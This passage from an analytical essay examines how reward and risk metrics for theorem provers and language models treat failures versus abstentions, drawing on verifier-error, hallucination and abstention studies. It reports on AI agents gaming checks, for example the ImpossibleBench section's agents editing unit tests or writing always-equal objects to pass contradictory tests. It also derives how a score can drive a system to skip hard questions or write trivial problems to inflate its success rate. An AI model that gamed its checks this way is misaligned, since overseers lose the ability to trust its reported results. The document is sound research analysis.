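| Abstentions | 40% | 20% |
| Combined risk (J) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
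| Failures as a share of attempts | 17% | 38% |

If abstentions fell in equal steps over five windows, the slope would be −5 percentage points per window, a clear improvement by this metric. But the system would prove no more than before and fail three times as often, and J would stay the same. Abdullah's companion metric, the slope of the success rate, would be zero. That would show that the system wasn't proving more, but not that it was failing more often.

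Abdullah requires uplift to come without a loss of stability and names several measures to check alongside it, but the failure rate isn't one of them. Elsewhere in the manual, he lets evaluators use the counts of all three outcomes over time, which would show the change immediately.

Abdullah writes in the manual that "we explicitly refuse to hide epistemic risk behind a single scalar objective", but in the next chapter he describes the learning rule as a procedure for reducing J. MathLedger admits in its guide to the demo that the manual contains "mutually incompatible obligations" and says the project confronts them only when it chooses one to implement. The learning loop was still inactive in the January 2026 release, so these conflicts come from comparing the formula with the prose, not from observing a trained system.

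### Can the update rule tell failure from abstention?

Abdullah could reply that the learning rule does not discard the distinction, because the update function Φ receives all three outcomes and could respond differently to each.

A learner could treat rejected proofs and timeouts differently while still aiming only to reduce J. After a rejected proof, Φ might lower the score of the step that went wrong. After a timeout, it might move branches that need less computation to the front of the search. Both changes could raise the pass rate and so reduce J.

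Φ can make J worse, however, if it makes the system avoid failures at the expense of passes. Suppose Φ pushes towards whatever preceded a pass, pushes equally hard away from whatever preceded a failure, and does nothing after an abstention. This amounts to a failure penalty of 1, so the system will learn to abstain whenever its chance of passing is below 50%. On a theorem with a 30% chance, the update therefore moves the system towards abstaining, which gives an expected J of 1, when attempting would give 0.7.

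This Φ might well produce a better system, but the system would be pursuing something other than J. Abdullah's sketch of a convergence argument would no longer apply either, because it tracks J and needs J to fall on average, apart from noise. He would have to replace J with a weighted risk, such as

$$J_{f,a}(\pi) = f \cdot \Pr[V(e) = 0] + a \cdot \Pr[V(e) = \bot]$$

with f larger than a. He would then have to decide how much worse a failure is than an abstention.

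## When a failed attempt does no harm

Policy A submits a bad proof for each of the 40 theorems it cannot prove, while policy B abstains on them. If the verifier is sound and the system releases only proofs that pass, users of either policy receive the same 60 correct proofs and never see policy A's bad ones. The two policies are therefore equivalent for users, and J also treats them as equal.

Under these conditions it also makes sense to attempt everything. If a system has a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98³², or 48%, and with 128 attempts it is 92%. A system with an answering threshold of 50% would decline every attempt and give up a theorem it could very probably prove, with no benefit to the user.

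Attempts matter for learning too, since a model that declines every hard theorem never produces the rare pass from which it could learn.

### Provers trained on pass or fail

Several teams have trained Lean provers on this basis. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one reward to proofs that Lean fully validated and a second, negative reward to everything else, including syntax errors and timeouts. A response that offered no proof would also get the negative reward.

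When failures and abstentions receive the same reward, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because group-relative training rescales the rewards within each group. If one proof in a group of four passes and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73 and each failure's is −0.58, whether the failures earn 0 or −1. A developer who wants to penalize failures more than abstentions needs a third reward value.

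Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, kept the two rewards and added a small one for correct formatting. Their main change was to let the model read Lean's error messages and revise rejected proofs. Kim and Yun gave 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, added their small penalties for individual proof steps, and subtracted the group's pass rate from each step's reward. A faulty step therefore scores −1.0 on a theorem that 90% of the group proved and −0.2 on one that 10% proved, so a failure on a hard theorem is penalized less.

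All three teams tested their provers on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. The figures below are pass@32 scores, the percentages of theorems for which at least one of 32 attempts passed. Failed attempts do not count against the score.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After pass-or-fail training | With more feedback from Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, further trained by Zhang and colleagues | 54.9 | 56.6 | – |
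| Goedel-Prover, further trained by Zhang and colleagues | 58.2 | 59.8 | – |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled (Ji and colleagues) | 63.1 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Ji and colleagues) | 75.6 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| STP-Lean (Kim and Yun) | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with STP data (Kim and Yun) | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 |

Pass-or-fail training alone changed the results by between −0.2 and +2.4 points. That is modest, and Kim and Yun's figures vary by up to a point between repeated runs. Extra feedback added another 1 to 2.9 points. Ji and colleagues' revised proofs, however, were additional attempts. When they counted only the first proof in each response, the last column fell from 68.4 to 64.7 for Kimina-Prover and from 76.6 to 75.4 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from trying again after a failure, which an abstention would have ruled out. Some of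 it may have come from the error messages and some from the extra attempt itself.

These results show that provers can improve slightly on a reward that treats every outcome short of a pass the same. They don't show that this is the best choice, because none of the teams compared it with a reward that scored abstentions separately. The models could also already prove the training theorems some of the time. Zhang and colleagues used theorems that their model had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts, and Ji and colleagues used ones with a pass rate between 1/8 and 1/2.

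### The Navier–Stokes attempt

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is a better example of a problem attempted at long odds. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question had been open for roughly 90 years when the company set its AI agents to work on it, along with every other open Millennium problem and a few others. OpenAI had some grounds for optimism, since its newest model had done unusually well on benchmarks and there were rumours that somebody had already solved two of the problems, but the record of past attempts was not encouraging.

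OpenAI suggested that some groups of agents work on versions of the problem in which the fluid always stays smooth, and that others work on versions in which it breaks down, so it didn't have to guess the answer in advance. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents proved that a fluid initially at rest can break down under a smooth outside force. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

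The other groups' failed attempts used computing time but spread no false theorems. A system that answers only when it thinks it has at least a 50%, or even a 5%, chance of being right might well have declined the problem. This supports taking long shots when a proof checker verifies the results, but it is not evidence about how to train a model to take them, because people at OpenAI chose the problems.

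### When attempts cost something

The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. When a smaller group of agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, which now looked the most promising.

J has no term for such costs, but one is easy to add. Let a pass be worth 1 and an attempt cost k. Attempting then gains p − k on average, so the answering threshold rises from zero to k. If the computing for one attempt costs a hundredth of what a proof is worth, a theorem is worth trying only when the chance of proving it is above 1%.

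The chance that another attempt will succeed can fall quickly as attempts accumulate, because the easier theorems are proved first. Ji and colleagues list the distilled Kimina-Prover as proving 63.1% of the MiniF2F theorems with 32 attempts at each, 67.2% with 128 and 70.8% with 1,024. If the extra attempts went only to theorems that were still unproved, going from 32 to 128 would have taken roughly 860 attempts per additional proof, and going from 128 to 1,024 roughly 8,000. If a proof is worth 1,000 attempts, only the first extension is worthwhile.

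When resources are limited, it is also useful for a system to estimate its chances of success, because it has to choose where the next attempt will help most.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

A verifier that isn't sound causes a more serious problem. Suppose a system faces 1,000 questions. It has an 80% chance of answering each of the first 500 correctly and a 1% chance on each of the rest. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. These are the expected results of attempting only the first 500 and of attempting everything:

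| | First 500 only | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 400 | 405 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 11.9 |
| Total passes | 402 | 416.9 |
| Combined risk (J) | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Wrong answers as a share of passes | 0.5% | 2.9% |

J improves when the system attempts everything, but about two thirds of the additional passes are wrong (9.9 of 14.9). Someone who relies on the passes gains five correct answers and about ten wrong ones, and can't tell them apart.

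If q is the chance that an attempt is correct and ε is the verifier's false-acceptance rate, wrong passes outnumber correct ones when (1 − q)ε is greater than q. This happens when q is below ε/(1 + ε), which is just under 2% here. As a rule of thumb, a pass is more likely to be wrong than right once the chance of being right drops below the verifier's false-acceptance rate.

Most users would want better odds than that. If a false acceptance does h times as much harm as a correct answer does good, an attempt is worth making only when

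$$q > \frac{h\varepsilon}{1+h\varepsilon}$$

This is the earlier threshold, λ/(1 + λ), with λ equal to hε. A sound verifier has an ε of zero, so the threshold is zero however harmful a false acceptance would be. With an ε of 2% and an h of 10, the threshold is 17%. With the same h, it rises to 77% for the language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500. The case for merging failure with abstention is therefore much stronger for Lean than for such a judge, where it is weak.

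Repeated attempts helped with the 2% theorem under a sound verifier, but when a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, they raise the risk of a false acceptance. If each wrong answer has an independent 2% chance of being accepted, 20 wrong answers to one question have a 33% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. Real errors are not independent, since a verifier may accept a particular mistake every time or never, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

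Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a verifier trained on examples can have a low average error on reasoning from a fixed source and still offer no guarantee to a system that revises its reasoning until something passes. The system gets many chances, and its revisions may look unlike anything in the verifier's training data. They therefore define a stronger goal, which is that on most problems the verifier should accept no faulty reasoning. They show that a verifier can learn to do this, but that it sometimes needs many more examples. If it sees only one randomly chosen correct solution per problem and must accept most correct solutions, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, rather than to the logarithm of that number.

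A developer may not notice any of this. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect accepted errors, or to guarantee reducing them without losing correct answers. They propose auditing some responses for actual correctness and using the results to correct the training. This makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely, provided the correction is stronger than the effect of the verifier's reward. Their experiments, including one with a language model, support the analysis.

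It matters which passes the developer audits. In the example above, a random sample of 20 from the 417 passes would contain no wrong answers about 55% of the time. A sample of five from the 15 passes on hard questions would almost certainly contain at least one wrong answer, but the developer can only draw that sample if someone or the system has estimated which questions were hard.

### Learning from a verifier that errs

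So far the example has held the model fixed. In training, the model changes in response to the verifier's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs.

Training can succeed despite random grading mistakes. On average, they multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. If the errors measured on MATH-500 were random, this factor would be about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model judge. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

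Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They trained a Qwen model with eight billion parameters on short Python exercises, sometimes reversing the test results for a whole group of responses. Reversing up to 20% of groups changed the final score by less than one point from the 89.0 reached without reversals, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two points. The intervals allow for larger losses (at 20%, the range is from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8). Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so when 20% of groups are reversed, the other 80% still push the model in the right direction. Reversing 10% of individual responses appeared to do more harm, although most of these comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

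In another version of the experiment, language models replaced the tests and predicted whether each program would pass. The best score during training was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0 with real tests and 48.7 before training. Even training with the weaker judge raised the score substantially, though each judge had only one run. The experiment doesn't show how to score abstention, because declining was never a sensible option. A response with no code block scored −0.25, which was lower than the 0 given to a program that crashed.

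Systematic mistakes can do much more harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines verifiers that consistently give the wrong reward to responses with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training slows, stalls at a lower level or collapses. Gupta and Joshi report that in the worst of these controlled experiments, the model's final success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. The model had learned to produce responses with the property that earned the false reward, and this would have appeared as progress in J because J is computed from the verifier's verdicts.

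A loophole doesn't always make the model worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak programming tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20. The model earned more reward without becoming more skilled, but it didn't get worse, and false acceptances did not grow over 800 training steps.

A false-acceptance rate measured before training may also be out of date by the end. In one comparison from the survey, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning, so it is only suggestive. If something similar happens as a model improves in training, a threshold based on the initial error rate will become far too low.

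### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean avoids these problems only if the formal statement matches what the person asking meant. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. Most only mark something worth a second look, but 398 came with a machine-checkable demonstration that something was wrong, and just over half of those were in a single benchmark.

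Some defects make a theorem impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Other defects make a theorem too easy to prove. One translation kept an inequality but dropped the part about when the two sides are equal. In another case, an AI system solved the formal version of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, but that version turned out to be weaker than the one Erdős had intended.

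Mistranslations that are easy to prove are a particular hazard for a system that attempts everything. If the system has a 1% chance of a correct proof on each of the 500 hard questions, and 2% of the statements are mistranslations that are trivial to prove, it will produce about ten proofs of wrong theorems and five of right ones, even though Lean checks every proof correctly. If the system writes the translations itself, J also rewards it for choosing ones that are easy to prove.

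In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) measured the gap for complete systems that start from a question in ordinary language. With the best pairing of translator and prover, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but only 49.2% had a proof that fairly matched the original competition problem. More than a third of the accepted proofs were therefore for something substantially easier. Much of the gap arose because the benchmark's own wording often simplified the competition problems. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected the benchmark, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

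Using a language model to check the translations may not help much. An automated judge approved 97.5% of one translator's output on the original test problems, while human reviewers approved 62.7%. For a second translator, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

How much an unfaithful translation matters depends on who uses the proof. Zhang and colleagues translated hundreds of thousands of ordinary-language problems into Lean, and their prover improved even though the translator scored only 49.0% on a test of faithfulness and completeness. A model can presumably learn from a valid proof of an unintended theorem, but presenting that proof to the person who asked the original question would be a false acceptance.

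### When failures reach the user

The remaining condition is that the system withholds whatever the verifier rejects. A proof-search program can easily do this. An agent that works on live files can't, because a failed attempt may already have changed them. An ordinary chatbot usually has no verifier between its answer and the reader. If a developer trains a model where failed attempts are harmless and then releases it where they aren't, its habit of always attempting will lead it to give wrong answers.

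## Evidence that two-outcome rewards teach models to answer too often

A learner that earns reward only for passes does best by attempting everything, but training is noisy and finite, so real models might not learn to do this. Several research groups have tested whether models abstain when they should, and most of the models answered far too often. It is less clear that two-outcome rewards caused this. None of the experiments used a proof checker, and none trained the same model on a two-outcome reward and on a different one with everything else held fixed. They also predate the leading models of late 2026.

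### What Kalai and colleagues prove

The best-known argument comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compares a language model to a student taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. Both score best by guessing when unsure, which is one reason models keep producing hallucinations, or confident and plausible falsehoods.

The proof is short. Consider a question with a finite list of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions such as "I don't know". A grader, g, gives each response r a score of 1 or 0. It gives every abstention 0 and at least one other response 1. The model may not know which response that is, but since there must be one,

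$$\sum_r \Pr[g(r) = 1] \geq 1$$

where the probabilities express the model's beliefs. A finite list of zeros can't add up to 1, so at least one response has some chance of being right. Its expected score is above zero, while an abstention's is exactly zero. A model that knows nothing about somebody's birthday can still expect about 1/365 of a mark from naming a date.

Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. It gives an answering threshold of zero, the same as under J. But the proof assumes the grader accepts some response, so it doesn't cover false theorems under a sound verifier or questions with missing information, where no guess can score.

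Most of the experiments use unanswerable questions, on which a model has no incentive to guess. If the reward is responsible for the model answering them anyway, the model must have learned to guess on answerable questions, where guesses are sometimes rewarded, and then guessed on unanswerable ones too.

A separate theorem in the same paper concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Even a model trained on error-free text will make errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. This helps explain why models produce false answers, but it does not address the effect of a two-outcome reward.

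### From benchmarks to models

Kalai and colleagues also surveyed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn a 5 or 6.

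The survey is small and covers public tests, not the rewards companies use in training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing. The proposed mechanism is that developers keep the data, methods and models that score well, and guessing raises the score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of this mechanism on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly but only 20.8% wrongly, because it abstained on 63.2%. J would be 0.79 for o4-mini and 0.84 for GPT-5-mini, so o4-mini would score better on J despite making nearly four times as many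 errors.

When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers would earn credit, its abstention rate fell to 1.5% and its rate of correct answers rose to 21.8%. Only about one in eleven of the additional answers was right. The model had evidently been abstaining when it could have guessed, and an instruction was enough to make it guess.

They then tried a simple safeguard on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores, with rounding:

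| Model | Correct, without safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but accuracy fell for every model, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone, or by J, would reject it. This is good evidence that the score can lead a developer to choose a model that guesses. It doesn't show what effect the score has as a training reward, because Kalai and colleagues trained no models. As a remedy, they propose stating in each question how errors and abstentions will be scored.

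A later model also seems to guess readily. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the 86% is presumably a share of the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right. If so, it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. These figures are second-hand and cover one finished model, and they don't show which reward it was trained on.

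### Before and after training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, which the prescribed dose depends on. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

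AbstentionBench's most quoted finding is that training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. The finding rests on two pairs of finished models. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B is paired with Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model its developers built it from, and s1.1 is paired with Qwen 2.5 32B. In both pairs the reasoning version abstained less, even on mathematics and science questions.

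But both reasoning models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, in this case reasoning written by a stronger model. Neither was trained on a two-outcome reward, although both may have learned habits from a stronger model that was. The 24% figure is therefore weak evidence about such rewards.

Tülu 3 gives better evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question improved during the first two stages, which used example responses and then preferences between responses. It got worse after the third, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A larger version of the model showed the same pattern. The comparison shows the effect of the third stage as a whole, but not of the reward alone, because that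 stage also introduced its own training questions. On questions with missing context, abstention fell sharply in the first stage, before any verifiable reward was used.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of them answerable. Software compared each final answer with a reference answer. A correct answer earned 1, while wrong answers and refusals earned 0.

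Refusal rates fell in all four models after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, refusal rates after training ranged from 0 to 16%. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know, so pressure from the prompts to give an answer can't explain the drop.

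Of these studies, this one comes closest to a direct test, but it has weaknesses. The models seldom refused even before training, so some models' refusal rates could not fall much. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words was scored as having answered.

### The reward or the questions?

Shi and colleagues' training data contained no questions on which a refusal was correct. To see whether this mattered, they replaced 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which a refusal earned 1 and any answer earned 0. They scored the answerable problems as before.

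Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable raised the refusal rate on unanswerable word problems from 8% to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 1% to 81% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Refusals also rose on unanswerable factual questions, although the added training problems were all mathematical. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by five percentage points or less, but it fell by up to ten points on one 40-problem test.

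So a model can learn to refuse unanswerable questions under a reward of only 1 or 0, provided that its training includes such questions and counts refusing them as correct. Leaving them out of training is therefore a large part of why models answer too often. The two-outcome reward could still be a cause, because adding the questions also allowed refusals to receive a reward of 1, when before they had always received 0.

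The remedy also doesn't address guessing on questions that are answerable but too hard for the model, where a refusal still earns no more than a wrong answer. Wagner's finding that answerability and confidence are largely separate suggests that teaching a model to spot missing information may not teach it to recognize its own limits, which are usually the greater concern for a theorem prover.

Someone also has to know in advance which questions have no answer. Shi and colleagues used a language model, o3-mini, to make existing problems unanswerable by removing or altering information. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of the results to be properly unanswerable. This method can't produce training data from open conjectures, because nobody knows which of them are provable.

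### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it hasn't noticed that information is missing, or because it noticed but answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They used a language model to judge from the reasoning of two open models whether each had recognized the missing information, and compared this with whether the final answer abstained.

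DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected that necessary information was missing in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. Each model gave an answer in about three fifths of the cases where it had detected the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that their reasoning models expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* likewise reports that reasoning models can detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

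A two-outcome reward could produce this gap. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model loses no reward by expressing doubt while it reasons, but it gives up any chance of reward by abstaining at the end. However, a model could also learn this pattern by imitating worked examples that express doubt and then answer.

Gu and colleagues did not test a two-outcome reward. The reward in their basic reinforcement learning gave 1 for abstaining on a question with missing information and 0 for answering it. On complete questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. They also tried a prompt that told the model to check for missing information, and a method called Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model must state whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it. These are the results on questions with missing information:

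| | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: abstained | Qwen: noticed | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Basic reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen's detection rate after basic reinforcement learning is 77.8%, which would leave a wider gap.)

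Rewarding models for abstaining on the right questions roughly tripled how often they did so, but the prompt worked as well without any training. So whatever made these models answer had not removed their ability to abstain. Judge-Then-Solve almost closed the gap between noticing that a question was incomplete and abstaining, but it lowered accuracy on complete questions by about four or five percentage points. It combined worked examples, a required format and several extra rewards, and Gu and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change.

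Longer reasoning is another possible explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at various lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, and made it answer. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose, while its abstention fell on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and did not improve on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The model was the same in short and long runs, so its reward can't explain the difference between them. A comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one may therefore reflect the length of the reasoning as well as the training. The effect of Gu and colleagues' prompt is ambiguous in the same way, because the prompt also asked for brief answers, and responses to the questions with missing information became much shorter.

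### Agents that cannot stop

A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a coding agent may have to keep submitting work until it passes or runs out of turns. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied this situation by altering the unit tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. In one version, the tests might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

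Many agents cheated when the tests contradicted each other. Some edited the tests. Others counted how often a test called their function and changed the result on the second call. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both succeeded. On 349 software-repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed by cheating in 54% of cases and o3 in 49%.

The instructions for these tasks told the agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but the software gave them no way to do so and returned each failed submission with feedback for another try. Zhong and colleagues then let an agent end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a relatively small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

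Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, without training them or changing a reward. They varied whether the agents could abstain and told them whether they could. The result is strong evidence that removing the option to abstain can turn abstentions into false acceptances, at least for the two OpenAI models. It can't show that a two-outcome reward taught the models to cheat. Claude's smaller response suggests that the option to abstain helps only if the model tends to use it.

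The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On simpler programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and in 1% under one that told it to stop if the tests were wrong. For o3, the same change lowered cheating from over 85% to 33%. The prompt mattered less on the software-repair tasks, where a looser one raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%. Allowing several submissions instead of one had a smaller effect still. Across all the models, it raised cheating from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

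A proof checker would block most of these tricks, since an agent whose proof has to pass Lean can't simply edit the kernel or redefine equality in the statement it was given. Kernel bugs and mistranslated statements would be the main loopholes left.

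## How the same score can produce too much refusal

The argument that J pushes a learner to attempt everything rests on the assumptions that the log counts every refusal and that attempts have no downside. If either assumption is false, the same score can push the learner to refuse. Once a learner starts refusing, it may also never get evidence that it should stop.

### Declined questions that leave no event

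Suppose a system faces 50 easy questions, each with a 90% chance of passing, and 50 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. If it attempts all of them, it can expect 45 passes on the easy questions and five on the hard ones. If it declines the hard ones, it gives up five passes. The effect on J depends on the log:

| | Expected passes | J if refusals count | J if refusals leave no event |
|---|---|---|---|
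| Attempt all 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decline the 50 hard ones | 45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The same refusals make J slightly worse under one counting rule and far better under the other, so the choice of rule determines whether training discourages or encourages refusal.

When refusals leave no event, J is 1 minus the average chance of passing among the questions attempted. The system can therefore lower J by refusing any question whose chance is below that average, and each such refusal raises the average. With five questions whose chances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the system lowers J by refusing the last two. The average is then 0.7, so it lowers J again by refusing the 0.5 question, and then the 0.7 question. When it attempts only the easiest question, J has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, but the expected number of passes has fallen from 2.5 to 0.9.

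Parts of MathLedger's design would allow the system to raise its score by skipping hard questions. In the January paper, Abdullah describes logged abstentions as attempts that did not meet the verification criteria with the resources available, which excludes questions that were never attempted. The manual's success rate divides successes by attempts, so switching from all 100 questions to the 50 easy ones would raise it from 50% to 90% and count as "uplift". Abdullah also says the policy can control which tasks enter the training stream.

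A system that writes its own problems can avoid hard ones without abstaining, by writing easy ones. MathLedger generates logical formulas and tries to prove them, and a policy with influence over that process could favor formulas like "P implies P". Abdullah foresees a drift towards "trivial proofs" and plans an extra score, based on the structure of the reasoning, to detect it. Some of the manual's ordinary measures would help sooner. The manual requires the system to reach set levels of coverage, speed and abstention before moving to harder material, and it tracks how deep the proofs go and how many statements are distinct. The coverage requirement is a safeguard if someone other than the learner sets the list of statements to cover.

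This way of producing refusals is a derivation from the scoring rule and not something anyone has observed in MathLedger.

### Ties that a small charge can break

When the system cannot answer a question, J is the same whether it fails or abstains, so even a small penalty for length or computing time makes abstaining the better choice. A developer who adds such a penalty only to shorten the proofs of easy theorems may accidentally discourage attempts at hard ones.

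Group-relative training changes this in two ways. If the score includes no penalty, every advantage in a group with no pass is zero, so the reward encourages neither attempting nor refusing. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the only remaining influence is the KL penalty (a penalty for departing from the original model), if the developer uses one. If training on other questions makes the model more likely to refuse, the reward on the hard questions does not counteract this.

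Such groups are normal on hard questions. If each response has a 2% chance of passing, 85% of groups of eight contain no pass. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point in its training, though that count can include groups in which every response was correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when the chance p of passing is small, the probability that a group of G responses contains a pass is about Gp. Doubling p therefore nearly doubles the number of useful groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct response and the model's relative performance at successive points in training. This doesn't show which caused which, because a weaker model will also fail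 whole groups more often.

A charge makes the rewards in a failed group unequal, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. Suppose three responses are long failed proofs that each lose 0.01 and the fourth is a refusal that loses nothing. The refusal's advantage is 1.73 and each failed proof's is −0.58. One valid proof and three failures would receive exactly the same advantages. Reducing the charge to 0.0001 does not change them. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this in general for small extra rewards, as long as they account for most of the variation within the group. The pressure to refuse disappears only if the charge is zero, or too small to matter beside the tiny constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero.

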